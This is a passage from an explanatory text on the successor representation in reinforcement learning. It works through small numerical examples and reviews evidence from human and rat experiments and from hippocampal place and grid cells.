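Some papers start counting visits one step later. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) defines the SR as T(I − γT)⁻¹, which leaves out the present visit and does not discount the next one. The entry linking the hall to the west box is then 0.9 instead of 0.81. The two versions contain the same information, because multiplying this version by γ and adding I gives the M used here.

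An entry in M gives the learner less information than a simulation would. With γ = 0.9, an entry of 0.81 could mean a certain visit in two steps, or a 90% chance of a visit on the next step and none after that. A second map with γ = 0.5 would distinguish these cases, with entries of 0.25 and 0.45. Momennejad (2024) argues in *Memory and Planning in Brains and Machines* that brains keep several such maps, some covering longer periods than others. Someone planning a trip abroad can then think about the flight and the hotel without working through every step between them.

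### Learning the map from experience

The learner does not need to know T to learn M. According to the equation M = I + γTM, the row for a state equals one visit to that state plus γ times the average row of the states that may come next. Each time the learner steps from s to s′, the row for s′ gives it a sample of that average. It can therefore correct the row for s by temporal-difference learning:

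M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

M(s, ·) is the row of M for s, and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 in the column for s and zeros elsewhere. This rule is the same as the earlier one for learning values, except that a count of visits replaces the reward and each column has its own error. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* points out that a learner can acquire the SR by model-free learning with a suitable set of rewards. Each column of M contains the values that a rat would learn if that column's state held one pellet and every other state held none. The learner estimates the actual rewards separately.

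Learning a map this way does not speed up the rat's initial learning. Suppose the rat starts with every entry at zero, has a learning rate of 0.5 and turns left on every run. The entry linking the hall to the west box stays at zero for two runs and reaches 0.10 on the third. Multiplied by four pellets, this gives a value of 0.41, the same value the model-free rat had reached after three runs. The SR saves experience only later, when the food moves and the rat can keep using the same map.

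Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) note in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that researchers have often assumed this rule without comparing it with alternatives such as eligibility traces, a refinement that gives credit to several earlier states at once.

### Swapping rewards and swapping routes

Two short chains of states show which changes the SR can handle. State 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, where the run ends with a reward of 10. State 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6, where the run ends with a reward of 1.

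With γ = 0.9, M(1, 5) and M(2, 6) are both 0.81, while M(1, 6) and M(2, 5) are zero. State 1 therefore has a value of 8.1 and state 2 a value of 0.81, so a learner that can choose where to start should choose state 1.

Suppose the experimenter swaps the rewards and places the learner directly in states 5 and 6, so that it discovers the swap without running through either chain. An SR learner changes two numbers in R. Multiplying the unchanged map by the new rewards gives 0.81 for state 1 and 8.1 for state 2, so both values are correct immediately.

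Suppose instead that the rewards stay as they were at first, but state 3 now leads to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. The learner discovers this on runs that start from states 3 and 4, without visiting 1 or 2. It corrects the rows for 3 and 4, so the values of those states become 0.9 and 9. The rows for 1 and 2 stay the same because the learner updates a state's row only when it leaves that state. The stored map therefore still gives states 1 and 2 values of 8.1 and 0.81, although their true values are now 0.81 and 8.1. The learner will start from state 1 to reach the larger reward, even though its row for state 3 no longer predicts that reward.

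Further practice corrects the mistake gradually. With a learning rate of 0.5, one run from each starting state brings both values to 4.46, and a second run from each puts them in the right order.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, found the same pattern in simulated mazes modelled on Tolman's. In one, an SR agent explored at random and was then repeatedly placed on a square with a reward. Its values immediately gave the shortest path from the start, even though it had not walked to the reward since learning of it. In another, a barrier blocked the agent's usual path, and the agent learned this only from the square next to the barrier. Back at the start, it still headed for the barrier. No choice of learning rate or other settings would have fixed this, because learning at the barrier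 did not update the SR's rows for earlier squares.

The table compares the three kinds of learner, assuming that each finds out about a change only at the place where it happened.

| Learner | Stores | Computes when it chooses | Gets wrong until it practises again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | A value for each state or action | Compares stored values | Changes to later rewards or transitions |
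| SR | Expected visits between every pair of states; the reward in each state | Multiplies a row by the rewards for each option | Changes to later transitions; new rewards that call for different choices on the way |
| Model-based | Single-step transitions; the reward in each state | Simulates what each option leads to | Neither, if it has time to simulate enough |

The SR requires less computation at the moment of choice than model-based planning, but more memory. In a maze with 1,000 places and four possible moves from each, a model-based learner stores about 4,000 transitions, while the SR matrix M has a million entries.

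M also contains a world model in the weak sense that an observer can work one out from it. If M is complete and accurate, the transition matrix is T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. But an SR learner that only multiplies M by rewards never calculates T, and T describes only what follows each state under the learner's policy, not what each action does.

### Why old habits limit the map

Every entry in M is conditional on the learner keeping to the policy it followed while learning. For the rat that always turns left, the hall's entries for the two boxes are 0.81 and 0. For a rat in the same maze that turns either way with equal probability, both are 0.405.

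This did not matter in the two chains, because the learner made no choices after the start. When there are later choices, multiplying the old map by new rewards gives the value of behaving as before, which may be well below the value of choosing well under the new rewards. Carvalho and colleagues describe such values as typically "a good first guess".

The guess can be poor even in a small maze. Suppose a left turn in the hall leads to a room with a box of four pellets and a box of one, and a right turn leads to a room with a single box of five. All the boxes are equally far from the hall, so we can ignore discounting. A trained rat turns right in the hall. When the experimenter starts it in the left-hand room, it goes to the box of four.

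The experimenter then puts ten pellets in the box that held one, and places the rat there to find them. The rat should now turn left in the hall. But its row for the left-hand room predicts no visits to that box, so the room still has a value of four, and the rat turns right for five. If it started in the left-hand room, it would compare the two boxes directly and choose the ten pellets. It makes the mistake in the hall because it doesn't account for the better choice it would make later.

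Russek and colleagues designed a test of this kind, which researchers now call policy revaluation. A learner that recalculates M from single-step transitions before every choice also fails it, because T includes the learner's old habits. Such a learner can cope with a barrier but would still expect to pass by the ten pellets.

The old habits usually come from old rewards. Madarasz (2019) points out in *Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps* that M therefore encodes earlier rewards indirectly, even though the learner stores rewards separately. M barely represents places off the routes to earlier goals, so the learner may keep visiting those goals or take a roundabout route to a new one. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) applies the SR to learning without reward, where the map also depends on how the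 animal moves while exploring.

A learner could avoid depending on old goals by using a map of where random wandering leads. In the maze above, this map gives the left-hand room a value of seven, the average of four and ten, so the rat correctly turns left. But if the right-hand box held eight pellets, the rat would turn right and miss the ten on the left. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, note that a learner using such a map chooses its next step carefully but assumes its later choices will be random.

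### Combining what several policies predict

One answer is to learn predictions for several policies and choose between them when the goal changes. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for tasks with the same transitions but different rewards. They also replaced states with features, such as how much food or water a step provides. Successor features are the expected discounted totals of these features, so a learner in a very large environment does not need to count visits to every state.

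The learner describes its current goal with a weight for each feature. A hungry rat might give food a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0, and a thirsty rat the reverse. If ψ(s, a) lists the features that the learner expects after taking action a in state s and then following a certain policy, the value of that action is

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

where w is the list of weights. When the rat's needs change, it changes w and keeps its predictions.

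The learner calculates this value for every available action under every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. For example, a rat might be in a hall with three corridors of equal length. The left corridor leads to four pellets of food, the right to four sips of water, and the middle to three of each. The rat has learned one policy for hunger, which goes left, and one for thirst, which goes right. It has also tried the middle corridor often enough to predict what is there.

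Without discounting, a rat that is equally hungry and thirsty values the left and right corridors at 4 each and the middle corridor at 6. It goes down the middle, which it would not have done under either of its old policies.

Barreto and colleagues proved that if the stored values are exact, the new policy does at least as well from every state as the best old policy for that state. If the stored values may be wrong by up to ε, the new policy can fall short of that old policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the shortfall could be as large as 2 units of reward.

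This guarantee compares the new policy with the old ones, and all of them could be poor for the new task. A second theorem limits how far the new policy can fall below the best possible one. The loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max · d + ε)

where d is the distance between the new weights and those of the most similar task the learner has solved, and φ_max is the largest size that the list of features can have on any step. The limit is often very loose. In the hall with three corridors it is about 85 units with exact predictions and γ = 0.9, although the rat actually makes the best choice and loses nothing. The theorem is more informative when the new task closely resembles an old one.

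Generalised policy improvement would lead the earlier rat to the ten pellets only if one of the rat's stored policies went from the left-hand room to the box that used to hold one pellet. The method also requires features whose weighted sum gives the reward, and Carvalho and colleagues report that in most work people have designed these features by hand.

### Keeping a map for each context

Madarasz also gives the learner several maps, but the learner infers which one suits the current situation. It assigns each map to a latent context, which stands for a family of tasks with similar rewards in similar places. To infer the context, it averages the rewards it receives shortly before and after visiting each place, and compares these averages with what it would expect in each context. The prior over contexts is again the Chinese restaurant process.

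At each step the learner samples a map according to the estimated probability of each context, then combines it with its current reward estimates to choose an action. When a new goal is close to an old one, the learner can retrieve a map whose policy already leads to roughly the right area.

Madarasz argues for inferring the context because generalised policy improvement can select the wrong map. Suppose one stored policy goes straight to a goal next to the new one, and another wanders widely. The first would be more useful, but its map may predict no visits to the exact square that now holds the reward, so the wandering policy can appear to have the higher value. In Madarasz's simulated maze, generalised policy improvement performed worse with ten maps than with four, which suggests that its poor performance was not simply due to a lack of storage.

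A learner that infers contexts must update its beliefs as rewards arrive, and it may use an unsuitable map before it has enough evidence. Having several maps does not solve the problem of a blocked route, because the long-range predictions stored in each map may depend on that route.

### Repairing the map by replay

A learner can correct distant rows without further travel by replaying its memories. In the two chains, after the transitions out of 3 and 4 change, the learner can recall its old steps from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4 and apply the usual update to each. With a learning rate of 0.5, recalling each step twice is enough to put the values of 1 and 2 in the right order, as two real runs from each start would be.

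Russek and colleagues built this into an algorithm called SR-Dyna. It stores each transition it experiences and, between choices, samples from these memories, favouring recent ones. To handle changes in habits as well as routes, it predicts future state-action pairs and updates each prediction as though it would next take the best action under the current rewards. In the simulated policy-revaluation task, 10,000 replayed samples let it find the larger reward on its first attempt.

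SR-Dyna has an advantage over Dyna-Q, an older algorithm that replays memories to update values directly. Without time to replay, Dyna-Q behaves like a model-free learner and fails every revaluation test, while SR-Dyna can still adjust to a simple change of reward because its old map remains usable. Both algorithms shift calculation to when the learner has nothing more urgent to do, so they reduce the work at the moment of choice more than the total work.

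A learner with a lifetime of memories might rarely reach the ones that matter if it replayed them at random. Momennejad suggests that it could prioritize surprising events, where surprise is measured by errors in predicting either rewards or future states.

Replay may not be the only way to correct distant rows. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess, 2019) proposes a learner that estimates how uncertain its predictions are and how errors in different predictions are correlated. A surprise at state 3 can then also change the predictions for state 1. Momennejad objects that the model does not readily explain why people take longer to respond after some changes than after others.

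### Planning around a default policy

Piray and Daw took a different approach, which they call linear reinforcement learning. A planner usually has to work out its best choice at every later state before it can evaluate an earlier state, and a change of goal may alter all those choices. Piray and Daw changed the problem slightly so that the planner can solve for all the choices together.

The learner has a default policy, such as choosing every available move with equal probability. It may depart from this policy, but doing so reduces its reward by a "control cost" that grows with the difference between its chosen probabilities and the default ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions, measures this difference. If the default policy gives two options equal probability, choosing one of them with certainty reduces the reward by ln 2, or about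 0.69 units.

Under this cost, and where each action reliably leads to one next state, the best achievable value of a state is

v(s) = r(s) + ln Σ π_d(s′ | s) exp v(s′)

where π_d(s′ | s) is the default probability of moving to s′. The logarithm of an average of exponentials lies close to the largest value in the average, so the formula comes near to assuming that the learner will choose well later. Taking exponentials of both sides leaves a weighted sum, which makes the equations linear. The learner can store their solution in a matrix called the default representation. It resembles M, but the learner can use it to find good policies that differ greatly from the default.

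The maze on which the SR failed shows how this works. Before the change, the left-hand room has one box with four pellets and another with one, so its value is ln(½e⁴ + ½e¹) = 3.36. The right-hand room has a value of 5, and the rat turns right 84% of the time. After the experimenter raises the one-pellet box to ten, the left-hand room has a value of 9.31, and the rat turns left 99% of the time. The rat has updated one reward and kept the same default representation. It would favour the left even with eight pellets on the right, unlike a rat with a map of random wandering.

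Piray and Daw tested the method on decision trees with seven levels of choices and random costs at each state. Its average cost was close to that of exact planning. The control cost biases the learner towards its default, as with the rat that turned right only 84% of the time, but this bias shrinks as the control cost falls relative to the rewards.

A barrier still makes the default representation out of date, since the matrix depends on the transitions. Instead of learning it again, the learner can add a correction to the old matrix. The SR can be corrected in the same way, as the two chains show. Starting from state 1, the expected number of discounted visits to state 3 was 0.9. When state 3 starts leading to state 6 instead of state 5, the row for state 3 changes: its entry for state 5 falls by 0.9 and its entry for state 6 rises by 0.9. The row for state 1 should therefore change by 0.9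 times as much, with its entry for state 5 falling by 0.81 and its entry for state 6 rising by 0.81. However, the corrected SR still assumes the old policy, so an SR learner may still choose badly in a maze that now calls for a different one.

Linear reinforcement learning works less well when actions have uncertain results. Piray and Daw's method for such tasks first makes a plan as if the learner could control every transition, then finds the actions that come closest to that plan. In one example, an action leads to a state where every further action wins or loses 10 with equal probability. The state's average value is zero, but the method treats it almost as if the learner could choose to win, and prefers it to a state with a better average outcome. The exact linear solution also applies only to tasks that end at goal states.

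### Predictions still need the right states

The SR is only part of structure learning. A learner that builds M from experience learns how states lead to one another and compresses many single steps into a form it can use quickly. But like the model-free and model-based learners, it must be given its states, and its learning rule does not discover latent ones.

Suppose states 3 and 4 in the two chains look identical, and the learner treats them as a single state, C. State 1 still leads through C to the reward of 10, and state 2 through C to the reward of 1. If the learner starts equally often from states 1 and 2, C is followed by state 5 half of the time and by state 6 the other half, so its entries for both are 0.45. The temporal-difference rule uses these entries to update states 1 and 2, which both end up with entries of 0.405 for each final state and a value of 4.46. The learner therefore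 has no reason to prefer either start, although state 1 is worth ten times as much as state 2.

More practice does not help, because the row for C correctly describes what follows C on average. A learner that counted the states it actually visited later, without relying on the row for C, would get the values of states 1 and 2 right. But once in C, it would still expect either outcome with equal probability.

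The remedy is to split C into two hidden states according to where the run began. A clone-structured causal graph, a model that learns sequences and allows several hidden states, or "clones", to produce the same observation, can do this. After the split, the SR again gives values of 8.1 and 0.81. Madarasz's model also uses a process separate from the SR to find the contexts. This inference process groups the rewards and determines which map the learner uses.

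Learners can also have more states than they need. *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* describes an agent that merges states if it can still predict future rewards afterward. The agent keeps every state separate while it learns a new task and merges states only after enough experience, because merging too early could produce groups that do not carry over to other tasks.

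## Whether people and rats choose as the successor representation predicts

Someone who chooses with an SR should adapt well when rewards move but badly when routes change. In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues tested people on both kinds of change with sequences of pictures arranged like the two short chains of states on which the SR failed.

### Changing the rewards or the route

In the first experiment, 58 people each played 20 short games. In each game they watched two sequences of three pictures, which ended in different rewards, and rated which opening picture they preferred. They then saw only the second and third pictures of each sequence. In eight games the experimenters had swapped the two rewards. In another eight they had swapped the final pictures, so that each middle picture now led to the other sequence's ending. In the remaining four they had changed nothing. Participants then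 rated the opening pictures again. They had not seen those pictures since the change, so in the games with a swap they had to infer that the better opening picture had become the worse one.

As with the two chains, an SR learner would adjust only to the swapped rewards, a model-based learner to both swaps equally, and a model-free learner to neither. People adjusted to both, but more to the rewards. The average difference between the two kinds of swap was about 0.4 times as large as its variation between people, and the average difference between swapped routes and no change was about 1.2 times as large. People therefore adjusted to changed routes much better than a pure SR learner would, and slightly worse than a pure model-based learner would.

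A mix of model-free and model-based learning cannot produce this pattern, because it would weaken both adjustments equally, but a mix of SR and model-based learning can. If model-based learning contributed 70% of a person's rating and the SR 30%, swapping the routes would shift the rating 70% as far as swapping the rewards. Because Momennejad and colleagues could choose the percentages to suit the data, the mix could have fitted any ratio of these two shifts from zero to one. Its good fit therefore adds little to the evidence for the SR, which comes from the difference between the two conditions.

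People also took longest to respond after the routes had changed, as we would expect if they did extra calculation when their stored predictions were out of date.

One objection is that new routes may simply be harder to learn than new rewards. A second experiment tested this with 88 people, who guided a figure through the rooms of a castle and chose where to go at two stages. In one condition, called policy revaluation, only a reward changed, but people had to foresee at the first stage that they would now choose differently at the second. The table shows whether each learner should change its first-stage choice, and how much higher people's odds of changing it were than when nothing had changed.

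| What changed | Model-free | SR | Model-based | People's odds of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | No | Yes | Yes | 22 times higher |
| Routes | No | No | Yes | 10 times higher |
| Rewards, requiring a new later choice | No | No | Yes | 12 times higher |

People did worse in the last two conditions than after the simple change of rewards, and their performance in those two conditions did not differ reliably. Difficulty in learning routes cannot explain the worse performance, because the routes stayed the same in the policy condition.

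### Other ways to produce the same mistakes

The simplest form of partial planning does not explain the asymmetry either. People revisited the middle stage after each change and could learn its new value directly, so a planner who looked one step ahead from the start and relied on that value would have succeeded in every condition. Such planning might explain why people often coped with changed routes, but not why they found them harder.

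Replay between the phases is harder to rule out. A model-free learner that replayed its memories would correct its values equally well after either swap. But an SR learner with replay, such as the SR-Dyna algorithm of Russek and colleagues, could adjust fully to new rewards and only partly to new routes. Momennejad and colleagues acknowledged that such a learner could explain their results as well as a combination of the SR and planning could. The slower responses are only weak evidence for calculation at the moment of choice. In a brain-imaging experiment published in 2018, Momennejad and others found that signs of replay during rest predicted how well people later revised their choices, so replay probably contributes in some such tasks.

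People might also have used their memory of particular sequences. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* models the same task with a system based on episodic memory, the memory of specific events. If someone recalls a whole sequence from the first phase and then looks up the latest reward for its last picture, they will get the swapped rewards right and the swapped routes wrong, just like an SR learner. In sequences this short and predictable, a row of the SR contains little more than a list of the pictures that follow, so the experiment cannot distinguish SR learning from episodic recall.

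We also can't tell whether each person mixed planning with stored predictions. The castle experiment tested each person only once in each condition, so the same averages could have come from some people who only planned and others who only relied on stored predictions.

### Rats and people in a changing maze

Longer routes give the models' predictions more chances to differ. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) compared nine rats with 18 people in a square arena made of 100 removable tiles. The rats ran through a real arena, two metres across, for chocolate milk. The people explored a virtual version through a headset for money, and fog hid all of the floor except the neighbouring tiles. The reward was always on the same unmarked tile, and the only landmark was a black surface along one side.

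After training on the complete floor, people and rats faced the same 25 layouts, each with some tiles missing. They had ten attempts at each layout and 45 seconds per attempt. Each new layout changed the available routes but not the reward's location, the kind of change a successor representation handles worst.

The researchers tested three simulated agents on the same layouts. The model-free agent used Q-learning, and the SR agent updated its predictions after every step. The model-based agent kept a map of which tiles it had found present or missing and used it to calculate the shortest route. All three started with the best policy for the complete floor.

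De Cothi and colleagues compared the agents with the rats and people by moving each agent along the path that a rat or person had taken and calculating the probability the agent assigned to each next move. The SR agent best predicted the moves in 70% of the people's trials and 60% of the rats'. It was also the best predictor overall for both species, followed by the model-based agent and then the model-free agent.

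This method scores an agent only on paths that a rat or person chose, so the researchers also let the agents find their own way, running 100 copies of each agent for every rat and person. Each copy had first learned from that individual's paths through the earlier layouts. The researchers measured how direct each route was, which way it headed, and how far it lay from the route that the rat or person took. The SR agent was again the closest to both species overall.

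On some measures, the model-based agent matched behaviour as well as the SR agent did, or better. On people's first five attempts at a layout, their routes were closer to the model-based agent's than to the SR agent's. The model-based agent also reached the goal most often, and over the last five attempts its success rate did not differ detectably from people's. When the researchers ranked the layouts by difficulty, people's ranking agreed best with the SR agent's, but the rats' ranking agreed about as well with the model-based agent's as with the SR agent's.

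People resembled a planner most closely when a layout was still unfamiliar. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that they planned at first and then relied on stored predictions, which take less effort. But the starting points also became more difficult from the first attempt to the tenth, so the change could reflect longer, more winding routes rather than greater familiarity.

Partial planning remains a serious alternative explanation. The model-based agent always found the shortest route on its map, which few people would manage. A planner that searched only a few steps ahead, or sometimes forgot that a tile was missing, would make more mistakes, and some might look like the SR agent's. The researchers did not simulate such a planner or a mix of planning and SR. They also left out replay, because replaying memories at random would have made the agents' predictions vary from run to run.

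Simple rules of thumb could also have helped. De Cothi and colleagues note that a navigator could do well in these mazes by choosing between a clockwise and an anticlockwise route, without planning each step. Rats also spent more time near the edges, and concerns such as safety and grooming may be one reason all the models fitted rats less well than people. The experiment supports only a ranking of three specific algorithms, with the SR first for both species.

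### How people learn the predictions

The SR agent in the maze learned partly by updating each state's predictions from those of the next state and partly from eligibility traces, temporary records of the states it had recently visited. Suppose a person sees A, then B, then C. With one-step updating alone, the person learns that B leads to C, but won't link A to C until they have seen A lead to B again. With a trace, the record of A remains when C appears, so the person can link A to C immediately.

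Kahn and colleagues looked for these two kinds of learning in reaction times. Participants saw 1,500 cues in a row and pressed the matching keys as fast as they could. Nobody told them that the order of the cues followed a random walk through a network of 15 points. People respond faster to a cue they expect, so their reaction times show how their predictions change from one trial to the next. The analysis covered three types of network, with 173 to 185 people for each.

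In the model, a number, λ, sets how much learning depends on traces. At zero, the learner uses only one-step updating, and at one it effectively relies on traces alone. The estimates for the three types of network were 0.75, 0.64 and 0.79, and fixing λ at one made the fit worse, so learning appeared to depend mostly but not entirely on traces.

Kahn and colleagues also tested for traces without fitting a full learning model. In some stretches of the experiment, a person saw cue S, then another cue, then T, and immediately afterwards S followed by T. A trace would have linked S to T the first time, but one-step updating would not. People responded to the final T about 30 milliseconds faster than they did in similar stretches without the first S.

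The equivalent test for one-step updating found a difference of 3.5 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant. But the test required a longer pattern of cues, so it had about 15,000 cases instead of 94,000. The result was too uncertain to exclude an effect as large as the one for traces.

The main rival explanation is that people expected whatever they had seen recently. A model based only on how often each cue had appeared recently predicted reaction times better than the SR did alone. Combining recency with the SR gave better predictions still in all three types of network, and better ones than combining recency with single-step transitions. One of the networks contained three clusters of cues. When the sequence entered a new cluster, people responded faster to the second cue there than to the first, as the SR predicts, even after the researchers had adjusted for recency.

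Recency is therefore an important part of the explanation, but not all of it. Kahn and colleagues also tried a model that calculated long-range predictions from single-step transitions, but it did not explain anything more. This counts against that form of planning. Replay is harder to rule out, because the brain might produce the effect of a trace by replaying recent events.

Traces would not have solved the problem of the swapped routes, because people in those experiments relearned the later steps without seeing the opening pictures. A trace would have had no recent visit to the opening to record.

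The participants in the reaction-time task made no choices, so they may have formed these predictions without using them to make decisions. Wientjes and Holroyd (2024), in *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior*, measured reaction times and choices in the same task. They analysed data from 120 people who acted as guides in a virtual museum and had to find particular paintings. The museum had 15 rooms in three wings, but nobody showed the participants a floor plan or mentioned the wings. Each of two keys led at random to one of two rooms. Repeatedly pressing one key tended to take a person towards one neighbouring wing, while repeatedly pressing the other key tended to lead towards the other wing.

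The SR best accounted for how quickly people responded, but their choices better fitted a model in which a person knows which wing holds the painting and keeps pressing the key that leads there. This useful rule of thumb does not require multiplying predictions by rewards. Wientjes and Holroyd propose that the SR helps people discover the wings in the first place. People whose response times reflected the wings more strongly tended to earn more and to reconstruct the museum better from memory. However, people who had learned the museum well by some other method might also do all three.

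### Reusing old solutions

Successor features let a learner evaluate several old policies for a new goal and follow the one with the highest predicted reward. In 2021 Momchil Tomov, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman reported that people behave similarly in a two-step game with changing rewards. Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) followed up by scanning the brains of 38 people as they played a simpler game (*Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*).

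On each trial, players saw the current prices of three kinds of gem and chose one of four cities. Each city held a fixed number of each kind of gem, and a gem with a negative price lost money. During training, the best choice was always one of the same two cities. The experimenters then introduced new prices that made the other two cities the best choices, and stopped showing players the results of their choices.

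For example, one set of new prices was 2, −1 and −1. A familiar city with 120, 50 and 110 gems would earn 240 − 50 − 110 = 80. A city that had done badly in training, with 140, 150 and 40 gems, would earn 90. A planner who knew the contents of every city would switch to the second city, but a learner who considered only the two successful policies from training would not.

People chose one of the two familiar cities on 69% of test trials. When they did, they picked the better one 93% of the time, so they were not just repeating a habit. They chose as though they were working out what each old policy would earn at the new prices.

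Someone who considered all four cities could also sensibly have reused the old policies if they were unsure what the two less familiar cities contained. People had visited each of those two on only about 6% of training trials, so they had seen much less of what was there. Those who made larger errors when they later estimated the contents of these cities also tended to reuse the old policies more. They had little to lose by doing so, since the best city would earn 180 and the better familiar city 165, averaged over the four new sets of prices.

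People's choices in the gem game could also mean that they treated similar prices alike, without estimating what each city would earn. Three of the four new sets of prices resembled ones from training. On the remaining set, people were about equally likely to choose the best city and the better familiar one, as this explanation predicts. Tomov and colleagues had found signs of the same strategy in a minority of their participants.

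To help settle the matter, Hall-McMaster and colleagues scanned people's brains and trained a program to recognise which city a person was thinking about from their brain activity. During the new tasks, the program detected the better familiar city in visual areas with an average probability of 28%, compared with 25% by chance. The signal was stronger in people who reused that policy more often. It was also present on trials when they chose something else, so it did not merely reflect their choice. A weaker signal in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, disappeared when the researchers excluded trials on which people chose that city.

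These signals fit the idea that people prioritized old policies, and they are hard to reconcile with the rival account, which predicts that people evaluate all four cities equally. But the researchers could not detect the numbers of gems that a successor-feature learner would need for its calculation. They also found no reliable signal for the old policies in the medial temporal lobe, the region that contains the hippocampus. The failure to find gem numbers there means little, because the method also failed to identify them in that region during a separate memory task designed for the purpose.

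The game also left out much of what makes the SR distinctive, because each choice led straight to a collection of gems and players did not need to predict anything beyond the next step. The experiment is evidence that people reuse policies selectively, but it does not show that they store discounted predictions that reach far into the future.

### When space and sequence disagree

In these experiments there was no serious alternative to the map being studied, but a person may know both where things are and what usually follows what. In *Hippocampal spatio-predictive cognitive maps adaptively guide reward generalization*, Garvert, Saanum and colleagues (2023) studied people who had learned both where a set of objects were and which objects usually followed which. An object's location determined how much reward it gave, so people could estimate its reward from the rewards of nearby objects.

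People's choices showed that they generalised rewards both between objects that were close together and between objects they had experienced in close succession. As the task went on, they relied more on location and less on sequence, which suited a task where location determined the reward.

Route planning does not easily explain the influence of sequence, because the reward depended on the object itself, not on what came after it. Simple association could explain it more easily, since people may treat two objects as alike if they met them at about the same time, without predicting how often one will follow the other. The spatial and predictive maps are also hard to separate completely, because someone moving through a space tends to meet neighbouring objects one after another. The evidence for a separate predictive map therefore comes from pairs of objects for which distance and sequence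 disagree. Even for those pairs, people used the map to judge similarity, whereas in the revaluation experiments they had to work out where a choice would lead.

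## Place cells and grid cells as a predictive map

People and rats sometimes choose as though they had stored predictions of where each step leads, but their choices do not show where in the brain those predictions would be. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, proposed that place cells hold them as an SR. In the traditional view, a place cell fires because the rat is at a certain spot, but in their theory it fires because the rat can expect to be there soon. It fires most at the spot itself because being there already counts as a visit. The theory also covers events unrelated to navigation. DeepMind's *The hippocampus as a 'predictive map'* gives the example of someone leaving work, whose hippocampus might represent the commute, picking up the children from school and, more distantly, being at home.

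### Rows, columns and a one-way track

For example, a rat might always run along a track through five places, from A to E. With γ = 0.5, which makes the entries fall off quickly, the matrix M is as follows.

| Rat is at | Cell for A | Cell for B | Cell for C | Cell for D | Cell for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
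| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the model, each cell represents one place and fires in proportion to its entry in M. Each row of M gives the activity of all the cells when the rat is at a given place. When the rat is at C, the cell for C fires most, the cells for D and E, which lie ahead, fire less, and the cells for A and B, which the rat has already passed, are silent.

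A column gives the firing field of one cell. The cell for C fires weakly at A, more at B and most at C, and then stops. Its field is skewed backwards, towards where the rat came from, because a cell can only predict C by firing before the rat gets there.

If the rat instead wanders, moving either way with equal probability and turning back at the ends, the cell for C fires at rates of 0.17, 0.33, 1.17, 0.33 and 0.17 along the track, forming a symmetrical field. In an open room, random wandering likewise gives roughly round SR fields, much like ordinary place fields. Most recordings of place cells are therefore consistent with the theory but don't support it. Better evidence has to come from situations where a habit, a barrier or a goal makes the animal more likely to go in some directions than others.

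### Grid cells as eigenvectors

Stachenfeld and colleagues also argued that grid cells resemble the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its pattern when we multiply it by the matrix, because every number is scaled by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. M turns rewards into values, so if the rewards form an eigenvector, the values have the same pattern.

For the wandering rat, one such list is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1. If we put a reward of 1 at each end of the track and a penalty of 1 in the middle, the values are the same as the rewards. Another is 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, which gives values two-thirds the size of the rewards. Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so Stachenfeld and colleagues set the negative numbers to zero. A cell that followed the first list would then fire at the two ends of the track, and a cell that followed the second would fire at A, C and E. Like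 grid cells, both would have several evenly spaced fields.

A brain could rebuild M from a few broad eigenvectors, which capture much of a large matrix. This would smooth out noise in its predictions and fill in gaps in its experience. The eigenvectors are the same for every γ, but the eigenvalues change. The broad pattern 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1 has an eigenvalue of 1.5 when γ = 0.5 and 2.8 when γ = 0.9, so predictions that reach further ahead rely more on broad patterns.

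The same patterns could help a planner choose subgoals. In two rooms joined by a doorway, the broadest non-constant pattern is positive in one room and negative in the other, so its sign changes near the doorway, the bottleneck between them.

### Fields that lean backwards

In 2000, Mayank Mehta and colleagues reported that place fields on a narrow track were symmetrical when rats were new to it, but skewed backwards after the rats had run repeatedly in one direction. Stachenfeld and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by raising the chance of moving right from 50% to 90%. With the same change on the five-place track, the cell for C has a firing rate of 0.24 at A and 0.49 at B, but only 0.07 at D and 0.03 at E.

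Mehta's finding counts against models in which a cell's firing depends only on the distance to the centre of its field, because neither straight-line nor walking distance changes as a rat gets used to running one way. The finding is weaker evidence for the SR, because any process that links a cell to whatever the rat passed a moment earlier would make its field skew backwards, even if the cell never came to represent a discounted count of future visits. To support the SR specifically, the length of the field's tail would have to match an independently estimated discount factor, and the simulation reproduced only the field's general shape.

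### Barriers and goals

An SR field ends at a wall, because a rat on the far side cannot soon reach the cell's place. Real place fields also distort around barriers, as expected if they depend on walking distance rather than straight-line distance. In a 2011 experiment, Alvernhe and colleagues put a clear barrier across the shortest path in a maze. Fields near the barrier changed, while distant ones hardly did. The SR predicts this because discounting limits how far the effect of a blocked step spreads. But a cell that responded to nearby walls would behave the same way, and the barrier also changed how the rats moved.

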